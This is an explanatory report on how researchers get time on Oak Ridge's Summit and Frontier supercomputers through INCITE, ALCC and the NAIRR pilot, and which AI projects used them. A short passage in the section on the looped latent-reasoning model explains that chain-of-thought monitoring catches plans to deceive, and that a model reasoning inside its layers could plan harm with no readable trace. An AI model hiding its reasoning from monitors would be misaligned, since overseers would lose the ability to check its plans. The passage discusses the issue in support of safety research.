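# Oak Ridge supercomputers as a public resource for AI research: INCITE and the NAIRR pilot

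## How outside researchers get time on Summit and Frontier

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) is a US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory in Tennessee that runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers for open scientific research. Its Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) serves outside users. Researchers elsewhere, including people who train and study AI models, can compete for free time on the facility's machines. Winners receive an allocation, a fixed amount of computing to use within a set period. The machines are therefore a form of public compute, computing power that a government owns or pays for and awards to researchers on public criteria.

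Summit, an IBM system, opened to users in 2019 and stayed in service into 2024, partly to support the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a federal trial of shared computing for AI research. Its successor, Frontier, debuted in May 2022 and was the first supercomputer to pass a billion billion operations a second.

### The machines and the node-hour

Both machines consist of thousands of separate computers, or nodes, connected by a fast network. Each node combines conventional processors with several graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in neural networks and in many physical simulations. Frontier has 9,856 nodes, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, each with four AMD MI250X accelerators. An MI250X contains two chips that software treats as separate GPUs, so programmers see eight GPUs per node, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, and almost 79,000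 in the whole machine.

Frontier's theoretical peak is about 2 exaflops, or 2 billion billion double-precision calculations a second. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which has DOE's other leadership computing facility, lists Frontier's measured speed on the High Performance Linpack benchmark as 1.194 exaflops in *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 75 high-impact projects*, which covers the 2024 awards. A 2022 DOE call reproduced in NJIT's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)* lists Summit's peak as 200 petaflops (0.2 exaflops), about a tenth of Frontier's. Each Summit node had six NVIDIA GPUs, three per processor socket, according to AMReX-Astro's *Managing Jobs at OLCF*. Another system, Discovery, will arrive in 2028, according to insideHPC's *OLCF Issues Call for Mod/Sim Proposals for Next-Gen ‘Discovery’ Supercomputer* (2026).

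DOE awards time in node-hours. One node-hour is one node for one hour, so a job that runs on 100 nodes for 10 hours uses 1,000 node-hours, or 8,000 GPU-hours on Frontier. OLCF charges for the nodes a job requests and the time it runs. A job that runs on six nodes for an hour is charged six node-hours, even if it uses only two processor cores on each. If it reserves an hour but finishes in thirty minutes, it is charged three node-hours. If a program crashes because of the user's own bug, the time still counts against the allocation.

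### Three routes to an allocation

DOE divides time on Frontier among three programs. According to INCITE's policy overview (INCITE, 2025), the largest, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), gets 60 percent, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) gets 30 percent, and the facility directors' reserve (the Director's Discretionary program) gets 10 percent. The other programs' documents roughly agree. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for ALCC gives a range of 10 to 30 percent, and OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* lists the director's share as about 10 percent of Frontier's hours.

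| | INCITE | ALCC | Director's reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Managers of the Oak Ridge and Argonne facilities, subject to DOE approval | DOE program managers and the leaders of its computing research office | OLCF management |
| Main criteria | Potential impact, need for a machine this large, technical readiness | Research quality, fit with DOE and national priorities, computational merit | Strategic impact and feasibility |
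| Size on Frontier | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | At most 2 million node-hours | Typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours |
| Length | One to three years, with yearly renewal | One to three years, with yearly renewal | 6 to 12 months for preparatory projects |
| Who may apply | Researchers and organizations in any country, whatever their funding | Researchers with funding and a DOE sponsor | Researchers and organizations, including companies |
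| When | Spring to June | November to January | Any time |

INCITE is the route for very large projects in any field. Its call for 2027 describes potential impact as "the predominant determinant for awards" and steers small requests elsewhere by requiring a special justification for anything below about a fifth of the average award. INCITE also sets aside 10 percent of its time for an early-career track. According to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026), that track is open only to people within ten years of their doctorate who have never led an INCITE project.

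ALCC serves DOE's own mission more directly. It gives only computer time, so applicants must already have money for the research. The money need not come from DOE, but applicants must name a program manager or sponsor and the DOE research area their work supports. According to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*, projects without input from a sponsoring program "will not be competitive." The pool on Frontier for July 2026 to June 2027 is 20 million node-hours, and *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits any one project to a tenth of it. The awards in *2025 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award* include 300,000 Frontier node-hours for a database of turbulence in fusion plasmas and 2 million for calculations of the muon's magnetism. On November 1 and March 1, DOE takes back a percentage of unused hours from slow users and gives them to other projects.

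The director's reserve mostly helps teams prepare for larger allocations. OLCF's *Director’s Discretionary (DD) Allocation Review Form* (2024) has one category for exploratory pilots and possible future INCITE or ALCC projects, and another for developing and adapting software. Teams use these small awards to get their code working on Frontier's AMD chips and to collect the performance data that an INCITE proposal needs.

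### One INCITE proposal, from call to queue

Teams seeking time for 2027 through INCITE, the main route, had to apply between April 8 and June 15, 2026. The previous year's window was similar, running from April 11 to June 16, according to OLCF's *INCITE 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). In *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026) told applicants without performance data to request director's time at least two months before the deadline.

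The core of the proposal is a narrative of up to 15 pages. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggest about four pages on why the research matters, six on its objectives and five on the computing. The computing pages must show that the project needs a leadership machine, for example by planning runs that use roughly 20 percent or more of it. They must also include measurements of how the code performs as it runs on more nodes. Strong scaling measures how much faster a problem of fixed size finishes as nodes are added. Weak scaling measures whether the running time stays constant when the problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The measurements should come from the application the team will run, and should include the time it spends reading and writing data. A separate table gives the node-hours needed for each milestone, and INCITE will not review a proposal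 without this table.

Review then takes about four months and has two parts. Panels of outside scientists, one per discipline, judge the merit of the research, the method, the team and whether the request is reasonable. A separate data and AI panel may also read a proposal where appropriate. Meanwhile, staff at the computing facilities check whether the code is ready for the machine. Berrill and colleagues count 109 peer reviewers for the 2026 awards.

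An awards committee of facility directors, science directors, senior managers and the INCITE manager works down the panels' rankings and uses the technical review to decide whether the top proposals are ready to run. The committee may grant less time than applicants requested. Applicants can appeal on procedural or clerical grounds, but the committee will not reconsider judgments of scientific merit. Under the 2027 schedule, applicants were to be notified in November 2026 and computing was to start on February 1, 2027.

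After a project wins an award, each researcher's institution must sign a user agreement with the laboratory before that researcher can log in. Each team member also applies for an account under the approved project. According to the webinar slides, users may not bring classified information, weapons information or personally identifiable information to the facilities. OLCF directs users with protected health data to a separate set of resources. INCITE assigns each project a specialist who knows both the machine and a related scientific field.

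Researchers with an allocation submit jobs to a queue. Priority rises with waiting time, but DOE requires OLCF to devote much of Frontier to very large jobs, so the queue favors them heavily. A job on 5,645 nodes or more enters the queue as though it had already waited eight days, and one on 1,882 to 5,644 nodes as though it had waited four. Smaller jobs get no such boost. Larger jobs may also run longer. The limit is 12 hours for jobs on 184 nodes or more, six hours for those on 92 to 183 nodes, and two hours for those on 91 or fewer. A 10-hour run on 100 nodes would therefore have to be split into two jobs. A project that exhausts its allocation can still submit jobs, but OLCF lowers their priority by the equivalent of 30 days of waiting, or a year once the project has used more than 125 percent of its allocation.

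Teams with multi-year projects must apply again each summer for the next year's hours. Reviewers then ask whether the team met its milestones and whether the plan has changed. INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* allow no extension past the approved term; after that, the team has to compete again with a new proposal.

### Cost, publication and proprietary work

Researchers who intend to publish pay nothing for computing time. Berrill and colleagues estimate that an average INCITE award is worth several million dollars. Recipients must send INCITE quarterly progress reports, an end-of-year report and answers to an annual survey, and must acknowledge both the program and the facility in their publications.

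A company can use INCITE for results it wants to keep private, but it must pay the full cost, and its proposal goes through the same peer review as everyone else's. Whether a project is proprietary depends on its output, so a team can run closed software or use confidential data and still qualify for free time. ALCC does not accept projects that require a fully proprietary agreement, but its industrial users can keep some of their work private if they release a meaningful set of results and data.

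### How hard it is to win time

INCITE received 108 proposals requesting 103.5 million node-hours for 2024 and made 75 awards, according to Argonne National Laboratory. It made 81 awards for 2025. For 2026, INCITE (2025) reported 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 awards. Proposals and requested node-hours each grew by about a third from 2024 to 2026, with no increase in the number of awards between those two years.

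The April 2026 webinar slides repeat the figure of 75 awards but give 142 proposals, one fewer. The total of 141 million is a rough measure because it adds up hours on three machines whose nodes differ greatly in power, so figures for a single machine are more informative. For 2026, applicants requested 82 million node-hours on Frontier, and INCITE awarded 37 million to 50 projects, with a median award of 700,000. Requests were about 2.2 times awards, slightly below the 2.4 that Bykov gives for 2025 in *2027 INCITE*.

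The overall success rate of about one in two overstates the odds for newcomers. In the 2026 round, the latest with overall figures available, 19 of 20 renewals succeeded, compared with 56 of 122 new proposals, or 46 percent. The year before, the rate for new proposals was 41 percent. Reviewers rated 88 percent of the 2026 proposals meritorious, but many teams were turned down because there weren't enough computing hours.

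### Where the process fits AI work badly

DOE built these programs around long simulation campaigns, in which a group refines one code for years and knows well in advance what it will run. INCITE invites AI proposals, but a team that started writing when the 2027 call opened would have waited almost ten months to begin computing, and longer if it first needed director's time for benchmarks. The AI models and methods worth studying can change in that time. ALCC is somewhat quicker, with about five months between its January deadline and the start of its allocation year in July.

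The demand for scale is a second difficulty. Twenty percent of Frontier is about 1,970 nodes, or nearly 16,000 GPUs. Training a large model from scratch can use that many, but testing an existing model, fine-tuning it or examining its internal workings often takes many runs on a few nodes each, as researchers revise what to try next. INCITE accepts large collections of small runs if software manages them as one campaign and the work would take too long elsewhere. If a smaller machine could do the job in reasonable time, the answer in the webinar slides is "probably no." AI teams may submit measures such as training samples processed per second in place of the usual simulation benchmarks, but they must still explain what science they gain by training at large scale and how they will handle the training settings that become harder to tune there. ALCC does not require proof of scaling, but it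 does require a DOE sponsor, which is an obstacle for AI research with no link to energy or the physical sciences.

Researchers may also need to adapt some of their code for Frontier. Most AI code is written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, while Frontier uses AMD's equivalent, HIP. OLCF says the two are very similar and provides conversion tools. It also warns that FP16, a common 16-bit number format, can make training fail on Frontier's chips because they round very small values to zero. It recommends using BF16 instead.

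A team training a model on 1,000 nodes for three weeks would use 504,000 node-hours, close to the bottom of INCITE's usual range. The 12-hour limit would split the run into at least 42 jobs. The team would have to save the model's state before each cutoff and return to the queue, unless OLCF agreed to a longer limit or reserved the nodes. Small experiments face the two-hour limit. A separate queue allows 24 hours on up to 64 nodes, but each user can run only one such job at a time.

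The director's reserve is in principle the better fit for modest AI projects. It has no annual deadline, and a typical award of 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours equals 120,000 to 160,000 GPU-hours, which is plenty for many studies of small and medium-sized models. However, its jobs wait in the same queue behind the large jobs that OLCF has a mandate to favor.

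## The NAIRR pilot and Summit's extra year

Researchers gained two temporary ways to get time on Summit in January 2024, when INCITE and ALCC had no new time on it to offer. One was the NAIRR pilot, a program for AI research and teaching led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The other was SummitPLUS, a one-time competition in which OLCF awarded time to projects in every field of science. SummitPLUS accounted for about 90 percent of Summit's use that year, and the pilot probably for far less than 1 percent.

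### How the pilot came about

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead a task force to plan a shared AI resource for research and education. The members came from universities, industry and government. They published their final report in January 2023 and suggested starting with a pilot (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*). That October, President Biden's executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to launch one. NSF launched it on January 24, 2024.

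The pilot mostly pools resources that already exist. Federal agencies offer time on their machines, while companies and nonprofits contribute cloud computing, AI models, software and teaching platforms. DOE's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* describes four parts:

- NAIRR Open gives researchers access to computing and other AI resources through a central portal.
- NAIRR Secure supports research that needs privacy or security protections, such as work on medical records.
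- NAIRR Software helps researchers use AI platforms, tools and services.
- NAIRR Classroom covers education, training and outreach.

DOE leads NAIRR Secure jointly with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). ORNL had already worked with the US Department of Veterans Affairs to build CITADEL, a security framework that lets researchers analyze veterans' health records on ORNL's supercomputers. *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024), published on launch day, lists Summit and CITADEL among the resources DOE offered pilot users. DOE also offered the AI Testbed at Argonne, a set of specialized AI machines from Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq and SambaNova. Its other contributions include scientific datasets and a training course for students.

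### Requests and the first round

*NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the first call for requests closed on March 1, 2024, five weeks after the launch. The call focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and was open only to researchers and educators based in the United States. The pilot chose applicants through a competitive review and matched them to a suitable machine or service. Projects could run for up to 12 months and had to make their results open.

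These terms suited small AI projects better than INCITE's do. One pilot team received 5,000 hours on a Texas machine called Lonestar, whereas INCITE expects awards of at least 500,000 node-hours.

| | NAIRR pilot, first call | INCITE |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers and educators based in the US | Researchers in any country |
| Subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Any field that needs a leadership machine |
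| Machines | Summit, Argonne's AI Testbed and several NSF-funded systems | Frontier and Argonne's Aurora |
| Length | Up to 12 months | One to three years |
| Deadline to decision | About nine weeks | About five months |

DOE and NSF announced the first 35 projects on May 6, 2024. DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) reports that 27 received time on NSF-funded systems in Illinois, Texas and Pennsylvania, and eight on DOE systems. Argonne hosted three of the eight on its AI Testbed, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*. That leaves five for Summit, or one in seven of the first projects, assuming that no project used machines at both laboratories.

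Frontier does not appear to have ever been open to pilot applicants. Taylor's list of the machines available at the launch includes Summit but not Frontier. In its May announcement, DOE told researchers who wanted its newest machines, at Oak Ridge and Argonne, to apply through INCITE by June 14. OLCF's *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) also lists Frontier's program hours for 2024 under only INCITE, ALCC and the director's reserve.

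OLCF staff used Frontier to develop tools for NAIRR Secure. They began a project with NIH to generate synthetic patient records from a national collection of COVID-19 data. Synthetic records keep the statistical patterns of the real ones without exposing individual patients, so more researchers could work with them under looser restrictions. The team planned to test open-source generators inside CITADEL and measure both the privacy risk and the usefulness of the results. It also built a question-answering system that retrieves documents before it responds, and demonstrated it on Frontier in November 2024. This joint development work between two agencies did not allow outside teams to apply for Frontier time through the pilot.

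### Why Summit stayed open

DOE had planned to shut Summit down at the end of 2023. In its launch-day announcement for the NAIRR pilot, the department said it would run the machine through October 2024 "to support NAIRR Secure." OLCF had already announced the extension four months earlier, in *OLCF Launches New Allocation Program SummitPLUS* (2023). It did so in September 2023, the month before Biden signed the executive order that created the pilot.

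Bronson Messer, OLCF's director of science, gave more practical reasons. Supercomputing centers usually retire old machines to free up floor space, and Messer said this had been the plan for Summit too, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Summit supercomputer has life extended by 12 months*. But in OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024), he explained that the data center would still be available in 2024, Summit was still the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the country, and many scientists wanted to use it. Abraham and colleagues say the extension was meant "in part" to help the pilot and a second DOE effort, which links experimental facilities to supercomputers. The pilot thus benefited from a decision OLCF had already made for other reasons.

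### SummitPLUS

INCITE and ALCC had expected Summit to close, so they had offered no time on it for 2024. This left OLCF with almost the whole machine to allocate and no program for doing so. It created SummitPLUS and took applications from September 18 to October 30, 2023. Researchers in universities, government and industry could apply, including newcomers to Summit, but their code had to be ready to run. OLCF's *Summit begins a new era* described typical awards of 100,000 to 250,000 node-hours and encouraged AI proposals.

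Specialists in computational science reviewed the applications, and OLCF notified the winners in December. Computing began in late January 2024, about four months after the call opened.

OLCF received 169 SummitPLUS proposals and accepted 108, or 64 percent. The awards ranged from 20,000 to 300,000 node-hours and totaled 19.04 million. OLCF promised more time than it had set aside so that Summit would stay busy even if some teams started slowly. In its announcement of the awards, OLCF counted 26 projects in AI or data-intensive science, about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest were simulations in fields such as aerodynamics, chemistry and astrophysics.

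Companies could also win time on Summit. Industrial projects used 3.8 million node-hours in 2024, about 18 percent of the program's total. One project, which simulated gas turbines at the energy company GE Vernova, used 2.65 million of those node-hours, more than ten times its award. Several academic and laboratory teams also used far more than their allocations, which helps explain how SummitPLUS delivered 21.4 million node-hours, more than OLCF had originally awarded.

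### How Summit's time was divided

OLCF has not published a separate figure for the pilot's use of Summit. That use could not have exceeded the total for all users in 2024, which was 23.7 million of the 32.4 million node-hours available.

| Summit in 2024 | Node-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| SummitPLUS | 21.4 |
| ALCC | 0.2 |
| All other use, including staff and vendors | 2.2 |
| Unused | 8.6 |
| Available | 32.4 |

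If OLCF counted the pilot separately from SummitPLUS, pilot projects can have used at most 2.2 million node-hours, or 9 percent of the total consumed. (One table in the assessment gives total use by the allocation programs as 29.9 million, but its rows add up to only 21.5 million.)

The true figure was probably much smaller. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues list the award and usage of individual Summit projects. Seven of the AI projects may be NAIRR projects, although the appendix does not label them as such. Their reference numbers are close together and follow those of the SummitPLUS AI projects, and two of their awards exceed the SummitPLUS maximum. Two of the seven, on lake water and on the privacy of medical images, match DOE's descriptions of projects in the pilot's first round. The first-round count suggests there should be only five, so some of the seven may have come from a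 later round or from the director's reserve.

OLCF awarded these seven projects 1.64 million node-hours, of which they used about 4,900, or 0.3 percent. The two largest awards, of 750,000 and 500,000 node-hours, went unused. Even if all seven belonged to the pilot, they accounted for only about 0.02 percent of Summit's use that year. GE Vernova's turbine project used more than 500 times as much as all seven combined.

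Timing is a likelier cause of this than a shortage of computing time, since more than a quarter of Summit's available hours went unused. DOE announced the first pilot awards on May 6, and its published plan was to close Summit in October. A team with a 12-month project would have had less than six months on the machine, some of it spent setting up accounts, moving data and adapting code. It would then have had to move everything elsewhere. SummitPLUS teams started more than three months earlier, and OLCF had selected them because their code was ready.

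Summit also appears to have hosted little of the secure research that DOE had given as the reason for the extension. Abraham and colleagues list three projects in Summit's enclave for protected data in 2024. Only one used any time there, a total of 906 node-hours. It was a University of California, San Francisco project to train a model on clinical notes with identifying details removed.

OLCF shut Summit down on November 15, 2024, two weeks later than DOE had announced. The machine had provided more than 200 million node-hours over almost six years of service.

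### The pilot after Summit

The pilot continued without an Oak Ridge machine, and ORNL's own scientists applied to it. *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*, published by ORNL, lists five pilot allocations and one INCITE award for the laboratory's teams. Xiao Wang, who shares two of the pilot allocations with Dan Lu, credits the resources to "the NAIRR pilot and NVIDIA." Dalton Lunga, who leads another of the projects, calls it an "NVIDIA NAIRR award." At least some staff at the laboratory that houses Frontier were therefore using the pilot to get computing from a company. ORBIT, an ORNL model that forecasts weather and climate, received time from both the pilot and INCITE.

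President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that created the pilot, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still running. It had made more than 150 awards by late 2024. By autumn 2025 it had served more than 400 research teams, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. In September 2026, NSF's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* reported a total of over 800 research projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 teams across all 50 states, including educators.

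GovExec (2026) reports that NSF planned to end the pilot in January 2026 but is now making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for an operations center. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award, worth $35 million over five years. It will run the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two will build a single national portal, coordinate the agencies and companies that provide resources, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent system. The award, about $7 million a year, pays for organization and services, so the computing still has to come from the partners and from other NSF programs, such as the one that funds Horizon, a large new supercomputer in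 Texas.

No law establishes NAIRR yet. The bipartisan CREATE AI Act would do so. Senators introduced their current version on April 29, 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026). In June the House Science Committee approved a companion bill 29 to 0, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it since. Until Congress passes the act, NSF and its partners can scale NAIRR back without a change in the law.

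DOE contributes less to NAIRR than it did in 2024. Its NAIRR website, which ORNL hosts, lists Argonne's AI Testbed, a student course on AI and supercomputing, and scientific data collections in fields from genomics to nuclear physics. The site still lists Summit, two years after the machine closed, and no other Oak Ridge computer.

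## Which AI projects received time, and what they produced

The best-documented AI work on Oak Ridge's machines came through INCITE. Researchers used one award to produce a set of open language models on Summit in 2023. Another award, which began in 2024, gave a University of Maryland team time on Frontier to study how to train very large models and how those models behave. By 2026, national laboratories led all the INCITE projects building large AI models on Frontier, and those models were for particular sciences.

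### RedPajama-INCITE on Summit

In early 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, with only a short description of the text it had used to train them. The company Together AI and several academic partners tried to recreate and publish that training data. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu et al., 2024) describes the result, a collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly three-quarters came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest included other web text, computer code, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

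To test the data, the team trained the RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on Summit. The computing time came from a 2023 INCITE award led by co-author Irina Rish of the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila.

Summit was already an awkward machine for this work, and the team had to adapt in several ways:

- Summit's IBM Power9 processors use a different instruction set from most modern chips. PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, had last officially supported them in version 1.9. The team compiled a newer version from source and built its own training software around it.
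- Summit's NVIDIA V100 GPUs cannot use BF16, so the team trained in FP16. To keep small values from rounding to zero, it used loss scaling, which multiplies the training error by a large factor. It also used lower learning rates than Meta had, so the model changed less at each step.
- Each node had six GPUs, which complicated splitting a model across them. The team spread each copy of the 7B model over 24 GPUs, or four nodes, and each copy of the 3B model over 12.
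- The network between nodes was slow, and other projects were using the machine. The team trained the 7B model on 512 nodes (3,072 GPUs) and the 3B model on 256. Using more would have meant processing more text between updates, which would have made the training less effective.

The 3B model trained on 800 billion tokens and the 7B model on just over 1 trillion. On HELM, a benchmark suite that averages scores over 16 tasks, the 3B model beat the similarly sized GPT-Neo and Pythia by 3 to 5 points. But it had trained on about twice as much text as GPT-Neo and more than twice as much as Pythia, so its lead is weak evidence of the quality of its data.

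The 7B model scored 4.1 points below LLaMA-7B and 1.0 below Falcon-7B, another open model. It fell behind only on tasks scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers, and did about as well as the others when it had to write out an answer. Weber and colleagues suspect that FP16 and differences from Meta's original data caused the gap, but they did not test the two separately, so it is unclear how much Summit's older GPUs hurt the model. A version of the 7B model tuned to follow instructions outscored LLaMA-7B and other open models of its size by 2 to 8 points.

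Other developers later used RedPajama data to train their own models, including Snowflake's Arctic and Salesforce's XGen.

### Maryland's award and the AxoNN software

The University of Maryland's 2024 award included 600,000 node-hours on Frontier, along with 100,000 on Polaris and 50,000 on Aurora, both at Argonne. According to the university's *UMD Team Wins DOE Award to Advance AI Using Supercomputers*, computer scientist Abhinav Bhatele led the project with Tom Goldstein, also at Maryland, and Harshitha Menon of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They wanted to design models that small laboratories could afford to run and to make it easier for academic groups to train large ones.

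Bhatele's group had already developed AxoNN, open-source software that divides the training of one model among thousands of GPUs. The difficulty is that GPUs working on the same model must constantly exchange results, and they can spend much of their time waiting for one another. AxoNN divides the work in four ways at once. It first splits each batch of training text among groups of GPUs, with a full copy of the model in each group. Within a group, it arranges the GPUs in a three-dimensional grid and splits each large matrix multiplication across the grid. Each GPU multiplies its own blocks of numbers, and the GPUs along one axis then add up their partial results. The total number of GPUs is

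G = G_data × G_x × G_y × G_z

where G_data is the number of groups and the other three terms are the dimensions of the grid. Thousands of GPUs can form many different grids, so AxoNN estimates the communication time for each and ranks them. In the team's tests on a smaller machine, nine of the ten grids it ranked highest were among the ten fastest.

*Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Frontier, from Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and from Alps in Switzerland. The researchers credit INCITE for their access to DOE machines. On Frontier, one type of matrix multiplication in a 320-billion-parameter model ran at only 6 percent of the GPU's theoretical speed, while others reached 55 percent. The AxoNN software now times each multiplication in three equivalent layouts at the start of training and keeps the fastest. For that model,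 this cut computing time from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds.

The largest run used 32,768 of Frontier's GPUs, about 42 percent of the machine, and reached 1.381 exaflops in BF16. BF16 arithmetic is much less precise than the double precision used to measure Frontier's official speed, so the two speeds are not comparable. Efficiency fell as the team added GPUs. Each GPU did 88 percent as much work in a run on 8,192 GPUs as in one on 512, and 54 percent as much in the run on 32,768. On Alps, 6,144 newer NVIDIA GPUs reached a slightly higher total speed. Each of these tests lasted ten batches, enough to measure speed but far too few to train a model.

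### How large models memorize text

The same paper includes a study of memorization. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which can expose personal information or infringe copyright. Singh and colleagues found that larger models are more prone to this, and that a large enough model can memorize a text after seeing it once, which they call "catastrophic memorization." As part of the study, they fine-tuned a 405-billion-parameter model on Frontier.

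They also tested a remedy called goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective. The model never learns to predict those tokens, so it has trouble reproducing a long passage exactly. This is the clearest case of safety-related research on Frontier among the projects described here. It needed a large machine because the problem is strongest in large models.

### A model that reasons without writing out its steps

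When the award was announced, Goldstein said the team wanted models with "adaptive compute capabilities at deployment," meaning that users could choose how much computation to use on a question. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind on Frontier and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. The Maryland award almost certainly supplied the computing time, since Bhatele and Goldstein are co-authors and the model closely matches the award's stated aims.

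This model sends its input through the same block of layers repeatedly before choosing each token, whereas an ordinary language model passes it through a fixed stack of layers once per token. More loops give the model more computation without adding parameters. The team trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens, using 4,096 GPUs. Because Frontier limits how long jobs can run, they split the training into 21 segments of up to 12 hours.

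The model's scores on reasoning benchmarks improved as it looped more. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later paper on similar models, describes runs of up to 50 loops, which use about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. This does not mean that the small model performs as well as a large one. Each extra loop delays the answer and, in standard implementations, uses more memory.

The usual alternative is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that longer written reasoning takes up more of the model's limited input space, while looping takes up none.

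Safety researchers care about the difference because they can read a chain of thought. Developers have people and software check it for signs that a model plans to deceive someone or break a rule. The loops inside Geiping and colleagues' model leave only long lists of numbers. A more capable model that did most of its reasoning this way could work out a harmful plan without leaving a readable trace.

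Written reasoning is easy to check, though it is an imperfect safeguard because a model can leave out what drove its answer. There is no equally convenient way to check reasoning inside the layers. Small research models give people a chance to develop other methods before developers use the design in larger models. Geiping and colleagues plotted their model's internal states and found that some moved in repeating "orbits" when a question involved numbers. These patterns show that the loops follow some structure, but people can't yet use them to read the reasoning.

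### NAIRR projects on Summit

The NAIRR pilot's time on Summit produced much less. Only two of the roughly five first-round projects there are identifiable: Virginia Tech's model of lake water quality and the study of privacy in medical images.

Neither project was about language model safety, and no first-round project on that subject is known to have run on Summit. The other three projects remain unidentified, so some of that work may not have gone to NSF systems.

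The RedPajama team's 7B training run on 512 nodes would have used more node-hours in ten hours than the seven projects that may have been part of the pilot used on Summit combined.

### AI's share of Frontier in 2026

INCITE's project fact sheets for 2026 list 51 awards on Frontier, totaling 37.6 million node-hours. (Both figures are slightly higher than those in INCITE's own summary.) Four of the projects mainly build a foundation model or language model:

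| Project leader | Laboratory | Frontier node-hours | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Jacobson | ORNL | 750,000 | Language model for networks of genes and proteins |
| Silvia Crivelli | Lawrence Berkeley | 700,000 | Language model for veterans' health records |
| Pei Zhang | ORNL | 650,000 | Foundation model of turbulence |
| Aristeidis Tsaris | ORNL | 520,000 | Foundation model for images of plants |
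| Total | | 2,620,000 | |

The AI projects together received 7 percent of the hours, counting only projects whose main product is a large, reusable AI model. Many other projects use machine learning to speed up a simulation or analyze its results, and several will produce data that could train AI models later.

Two projects are borderline cases of AI research. Randy Churchill of Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory received 600,000 node-hours to build an AI substitute for simulations of plasma turbulence, but the team must first run more than a million of those simulations to create its training data. Dima Kozakov of Stony Brook University received 700,000 node-hours to train and run deep-learning models of how proteins interact in disease. Counting both would raise the AI share to 10.4 percent.

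The total includes no Frontier time for three other 2026 projects, but they are unlikely to change the result:

- Sudershan Gangrade of ORNL simulates floods with a conventional physics model, according to ALCF's *A Climate-Informed, Large-Scale, and High-Resolution Inundation Modeling Framework* (ALCF is the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility).
- William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley uses machine learning to study extreme weather, but OLCF's announcement of the awards lists only time on Polaris.
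- Rao Kotamarthi of Argonne leads an Earth-system prediction project called AERIS, according to ALCF's *2025 Science Report* (2025). If his 2026 award is for similar work and includes Frontier time, the AI share would be somewhat higher. However, the 51 awards already slightly exceed INCITE's own total for Frontier, which leaves little room for another.

INCITE does not appear to have published its 2027 awards as of early December 2026.

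Crivelli's project continues earlier work on Frontier. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* lists a previous award of 200,000 node-hours for clinical language models. Her team has used INCITE time to train two models, with 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion parameters, on records from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Both models can process only 4,096 tokens at once, about 3 percent of an average patient's history. The team now plans a model with 100 billion parameters that can handle much longer records, to identify patients at risk of suicide and predict frailty.

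Jacobson's team is fine-tuning Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, on data about how genes, proteins and other molecules affect one another. The team calls this a "mechanistic" language model. The word refers to biological mechanisms, not to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

Tsaris's team is training a model on many kinds of plant images, from laboratory scans of roots to satellite pictures, with a focus on crops grown for energy.

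INCITE's largest language-model award for 2026 went to AuroraGPT, an Argonne project led by Rick Stevens to build a family of models for science. It received 3 million node-hours on Aurora. The team plans models ranging from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters.

### Two meanings of "trustworthy"

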